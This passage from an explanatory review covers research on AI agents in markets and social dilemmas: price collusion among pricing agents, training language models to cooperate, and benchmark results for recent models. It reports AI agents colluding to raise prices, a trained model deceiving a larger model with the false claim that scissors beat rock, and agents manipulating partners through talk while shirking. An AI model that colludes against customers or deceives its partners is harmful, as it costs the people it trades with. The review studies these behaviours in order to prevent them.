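With w = 1, a weight of v = 0.5 only brings total output back to 80, the amount selfish firms would make. At v = 1, the firms make 120 units and the price falls to the production cost of zero. Customers then gain 7,200 and the firms earn nothing, so few owners would choose such an agent. The designer also has to know who the outsiders are and estimate their welfare, which is harder than reading another agent's reward.

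Rules can restore competitive prices without requiring sellers to care about anyone else. Deshpande and Jacobson did this by requiring only the few largest firms to choose their best reply to the market. This works if the remaining firms are self-interested and start competing again. In the worked example, it would fail if the unregulated firm had w = 1, because that firm would respond to a selfish rival by closing down, leaving the price at 60.

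Penalties also reduced collusion in *Institutional AI* (2026), which tested language models in quantity competition, with 90 runs under each set of rules. Without enforcement, about half the runs reached the most severe of four levels of collusion. When an outside institution could warn, fine or suspend firms, about half stayed at the lowest level. Merely telling the models not to collude had small and inconsistent effects, and GPT-5 Mini colluded slightly more on average. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model did respond to instructions to avoid collusion. A prompt may therefore help in some markets, but it is a weak safeguard on its own.

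Keppo and colleagues mainly studied whether differences between sellers prevent collusion. Most of their sellers used the language model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers made sellers patient or short-sighted by changing the period over which each was told to maximise profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
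| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learner that is still learning | 8% |
| A language model and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four patient language models | 11% |
| Five patient language models | 3% |

The language models and Q-learners had learned to set prices in entirely different ways, and they never reached lasting collusion within 1,000 periods. Separate training can therefore protect customers. Hammond and colleagues also mention experiments in which enforcing decentralised learning reduced collusion. But the two models of different sizes colluded almost as much as two identical ones, with the larger model leading on price and the smaller one following.

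Using models from different companies may not be enough to prevent collusion. Lee found no significant difference in collusion overall between mixed markets and single-model markets, perhaps because the companies all train their models on many of the same texts about pricing. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the single-model markets for the same models, and those that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with one seller using a model from each of the four companies was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Having four sellers also did not protect customers when the sellers used Claude or Gemini, although it largely did with DeepSeek-R1 in Keppo and colleagues' experiments.

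## Language-model agents in social dilemmas

Most of the agents described so far were small neural networks trained from scratch. A language model is trained on a great deal of human writing about promises, fairness and revenge before it plays its first game, so it might keep cooperating where a small network learns to defect.

### What ordinary training does to a language model

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues tested this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, first released in November 2025, with three two-player games of ten rounds each. One is the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt leaves out the game's name and calls the actions A and B, to make it harder for a model to repeat what it has read about the game. In another, Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 apiece to a player, and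 both players see all the values. Each player demands a number of each item, and if the demands for an item exceed the supply, the players split it in proportion to their demands.

Trust-and-Split adds conversation. The players divide ten coins, and each privately holds a hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, which may be a lie, and then makes its demand. If both demand all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If the player with the losing hand demands nothing, its partner gets 100, and over many rounds both average 50. A player with the losing hand that demands everything gains 5 and reduces its partner's return by 50. An agent would stop doing this at a λ of about 0.09, so cooperation here requires very little concern for the partner.

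The researchers trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with ordinary reinforcement learning. Each model played against itself, and each player was rewarded only for its own points. Every model ended up greedy in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all of them initially earned more than constant defectors would, but training eliminated the difference. In Trust-and-Split, the trained models told each other honestly which hand they held and then demanded all the coins. These models have only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones might not give up cooperation as easily.

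### Advantage Alignment in language models

Advantage Alignment, described earlier, makes an agent favour or oppose its partner depending on how the game has gone for the agent so far. The method needs an estimate of each move's advantage. Small agents can train a second network to estimate it, but such networks are unreliable for language models. Piche and colleagues instead run several complete games from the same random starting conditions and compare the agent's return in each game with its average return in the others. In about half the training games, the agent plays an earlier version of itself, which keeps it from adapting only to its own latest habits.

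They trained Qwen-2.5-7B eight times on each game. The table gives average rewards per round, with the first-named agent's reward first. Greedy agents demand everything. The cooperators follow a fixed rule in Split No-Comm, while in Trust-and-Split they are models trained on the sum of both players' rewards (λ = 0.5).

| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
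| Two cooperators | 127.5 each | 49.9 each |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent and greedy agent | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

An agent that always demands everything is guaranteed an average of 82.5 in Split No-Comm and 27.5 in Trust-and-Split. Against a greedy partner, the cooperators fell 14.2 and 10 points short of these levels, while the Advantage Alignment agents fell only 0.5 and 1.3 points short. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and lost only the first round to a defector. They also took advantage of unconditional cooperators, which in Split No-Comm earned them more than mutual cooperation would have, as expected of agents that pursue only their own return.

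The averages for Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split each include two training runs, out of eight, that ended in greedy play. Without those runs, the Trust-and-Split agents averaged about 46 out of a maximum of 50 when playing copies of themselves. But the researchers never paired agents from different runs, so agents that had learned to cooperate in different ways might still mistake each other for defectors. When the researchers trained another model, Olmo 3 7B, on Trust-and-Split with the same settings, all three runs broke down into malformed text.

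### Language models trained to exploit

Piche and colleagues then looked for weaknesses by training Qwen-2.5-7B to earn as much as it could against a partner that did not learn. In Trust-and-Split, it began exploiting GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, after about 50 training steps. One trick was to claim that scissors beat rock, and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and demanded less. GPT-5 nano, a small model from August 2025, also accepted this kind of lie, though the researchers ran that test only once.

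Both exploited agents were set to low reasoning effort, and GPT-OSS-120B used its reasoning for arithmetic instead of checking the claim. They may have lost because they checked too little, not because they gave weight to their partner's returns. More reasoning might have protected them, but the researchers did not test this.

A learner trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent could not exploit it and learned to cooperate. Lerer and Peysakhovich found the same when they trained small networks against their conditional cooperator in Coins. The Advantage Alignment test is limited, though, because the learner started from the same base model and used only ordinary reinforcement learning.

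### Training on moral rewards

Other researchers reward language models directly for moral behaviour. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained Gemma2-2b, a model with about 2 billion parameters, to play a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 against a tit-for-tat partner. They compared a reward for the model's own points with two of the moral rewards from their earlier experiments, a utilitarian reward equal to the sum of both payoffs and a deontological penalty for defecting against a cooperator.

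When the reward was its own points, the model learned to defect all the time. Steady cooperation earns more against tit-for-tat, so training probably treated each round separately and didn't credit the model for its effect on the partner's next move. The model trained with the utilitarian reward learned to cooperate, and the one trained with the deontological reward almost never defected after its partner had cooperated. A model first trained to be selfish could still learn from either moral reward, and then behaved much like a model trained on that reward from the start.

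The researchers then gave the models four new games with new names for the actions. The deontological model still almost never defected against a cooperator. The utilitarian model cooperated whatever the payoffs, even in a game where mutual "defection" pays each player 4 and mutual "cooperation" pays each player 1. It had learned to choose a particular action rather than to work out which action gives the highest total.

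These tests used a partner that moved at random, so they do not directly show how the models would fare against a selfish one. The utilitarian model would probably be exploited, like the utilitarian learners in the earlier experiments. The deontological model mostly defected after its partner had defected, so it should lose less. However, its reward does not favour retaliation, and it tended to cooperate during training.

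The learned behaviour also depended on the format of the prompt. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two action names used in training, the models kept choosing the same names, so the selfish model appeared cooperative. When they replaced the table of payoffs with an everyday situation, such as whether to help a flatmate clean, the models' choices became closer to random.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes training GPT-4o to imitate the best moves computed for a selfish or a morally motivated player, rather than having it learn by trial and error. However it is trained, a model that learns to cooperate may not learn to protect itself. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier findings that ethical constraints can encourage cooperation but may make models easier to exploit.

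### Asking a model to be prosocial

Prompting a model takes much less compute than training it. Tennant and colleagues tried to compare the two by telling the untrained Gemma model to follow each moral value, but it did not give valid answers with or without the instruction. Piche and colleagues told an untrained Qwen model to play tit-for-tat and explained what this meant in each game. The model roughly followed the strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but did not cooperate reliably in the other two games.

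In Wang, Zhang and Chen (2025), *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory*, three copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded goods for ten rounds. Each received 15 units of its own good per round. A set of three different goods was worth 9, a pair 4 and a single item 1. The agents negotiated before trading but could break their promises. Those prompted to be prosocial finished with an average of 343.0, compared with 300.3 for those prompted to be "proself". The proself agents more often delivered less than they had promised.

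Under the game's rules, an agent that never traded would have ended with 195, and perfect sharing would have given each agent 495. The prosocial groups therefore achieved about half of the possible gain and the proself groups about a third. This difference is uncertain because the totals varied widely, with standard deviations of 84.1 and 108.8. With three agents in each of five runs, the standard error of the difference would be about 35, almost as large as the difference. Each group also appears to have contained only one type of agent, so no prosocial agent had to deal with a selfish one.

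Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen did mix the types in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*. Five copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash played Port of Mars, a game about a settlement whose shared infrastructure wears out. Players spend time either on repairs or on earning points for themselves, and everyone scores 0 if the infrastructure fails. Each player's prompt explained social value orientation and assigned the player an orientation angle.

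| | Player at −15° | Player at 60° |
|---|---|---|
| Average points | 10 | 4 |
| Time spent on repairs per round | 3 blocks | 7 blocks |
| Chances taken to score at the settlement's expense | 60% | 20% |

The prompts clearly changed what the players did, and the competitive player gained from the altruist's work. It is less clear whether the altruist was exploited in the full sense. The settlement survived in 81% of games, and the failures came when the players with high angles did fewer repairs. The altruist would have risked ending with nothing if it had done less, much like the lone cooperator in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

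Players at −15° also sometimes used the conversation to their advantage when they were leaders, urging the others to put the settlement first while planning to contribute as little as possible themselves. Even so, the settlements they led survived more often than those led by players at 30° or 60°, perhaps because the altruists were already contributing nearly as much as they could.

### Tests of models from 2025 and 2026

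Without special training or a prosocial prompt, language models differ widely in how much they cooperate. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), earlier studies found that GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 cooperated at least as much as people typically do, while GPT-4 never cooperated again after the other player defected once. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models, mostly in games of ten rounds. The table gives cooperation rates in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

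| Model | Overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The overall rates are not fully comparable because Opus 4.6 faced only fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, once each per game, while the smaller models also played one another. A model that retaliates will cooperate less when it meets more defectors. The last two columns partly correct for this and still show a large difference.

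Opus 4.6 behaves more like tit-for-tat than like an agent that puts a fixed weight on its partner's return. In the main version of the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a fixed-weight agent would cooperate with defectors at least as readily as with cooperators.

All players knew that round 10 would be the last, and models that had looked similar until then behaved differently in it. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 but never in round 10, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10. Affonso suggests that the model values cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not reason backwards from the end. Either way, a partner that defects only in the last round would often exploit it.

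*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, telling each to maximise its own points. In one-round games, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B nearly always defected. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, often cooperated, and it earned less than it would have if everyone had defected. The researchers then changed the rules and calculated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned most. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

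| Rules | Equal mix of models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Changing partners with visible records | 0.23–0.32 | not calculated |
| A mediator that can play for those who delegate to it | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection removed cooperation from the one-round games and strengthened it under rules that made cooperation advantageous. Tewolde and colleagues prefer such rules to prosocial prompts and moral training, which work only if users or developers choose to apply them. However, the mediators and contracts in their games were always enforced. The models also did poorly when they had to judge new partners by their records, cooperating less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

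### How much toy games can show

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that games like these give no robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave once deployed. The games are much simpler than real situations, and the models' training data probably includes descriptions of them. Small changes in wording can change a model's choices. A model may cooperate because it is bad at pursuing its goal, which would be falsely reassuring, or because it recognises that it is being tested.

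A language model's cooperation rate can change with its prompt, its partners and the length of its memory, so a single rate describes the model only under the conditions tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about 70% of the time in Affonso's repeated games, but it defected in the one-round games where Tewolde and colleagues told it to maximise its points. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time in one game when it saw only the last round, but 25% when it saw the last 80. Gemma-3-12B stayed at about 100% throughout.

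There is now less reason to worry that models are not strategic enough. Gemini 3 Pro suddenly defected in the last round, as a strategic player would, and most of the reasoning that Tewolde and colleagues examined referred to the model's own payoff. But a model could also have learned last-round defection from textbooks, so this does not show how it would act in an unfamiliar situation. Slumbers and colleagues chose Port of Mars partly because little has been written about it.

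The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes studying properties of agents, such as altruism, spite, trustworthiness, the ability to judge whether others can be trusted, and exploitability, instead of whole scenarios. Researchers would measure each property with many different tasks and separately study how it affects the outcome when agents interact. This would make it easier to distinguish a model's motives from its reasoning ability, and to design tasks that do not look like tests. The Foundation acknowledges that the approach may be sensitive to how researchers define each property, and that an agent may show a property in one group but not in another.

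Whether a model can be exploited is easier to test in games than in real negotiations, because the payoffs are known and researchers can calculate what an agent could have guaranteed itself and how far it fell short. Evidence of weakness also carries over to other settings better than evidence of good behaviour. A model that cooperates in Trust-and-Split may not cooperate elsewhere, but if it accepts a false claim that scissors beat rock, a dishonest partner could look for the same fault in other settings.

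The Foundation accepts that simulated games can test predictions about properties. For example, a model that scores high on altruism but low on judging whom to trust should lose more to a selfish partner than an equally altruistic model with better judgement. That prediction would fail for agents like those of Albarracin and colleagues, whose better judgement did not protect them.
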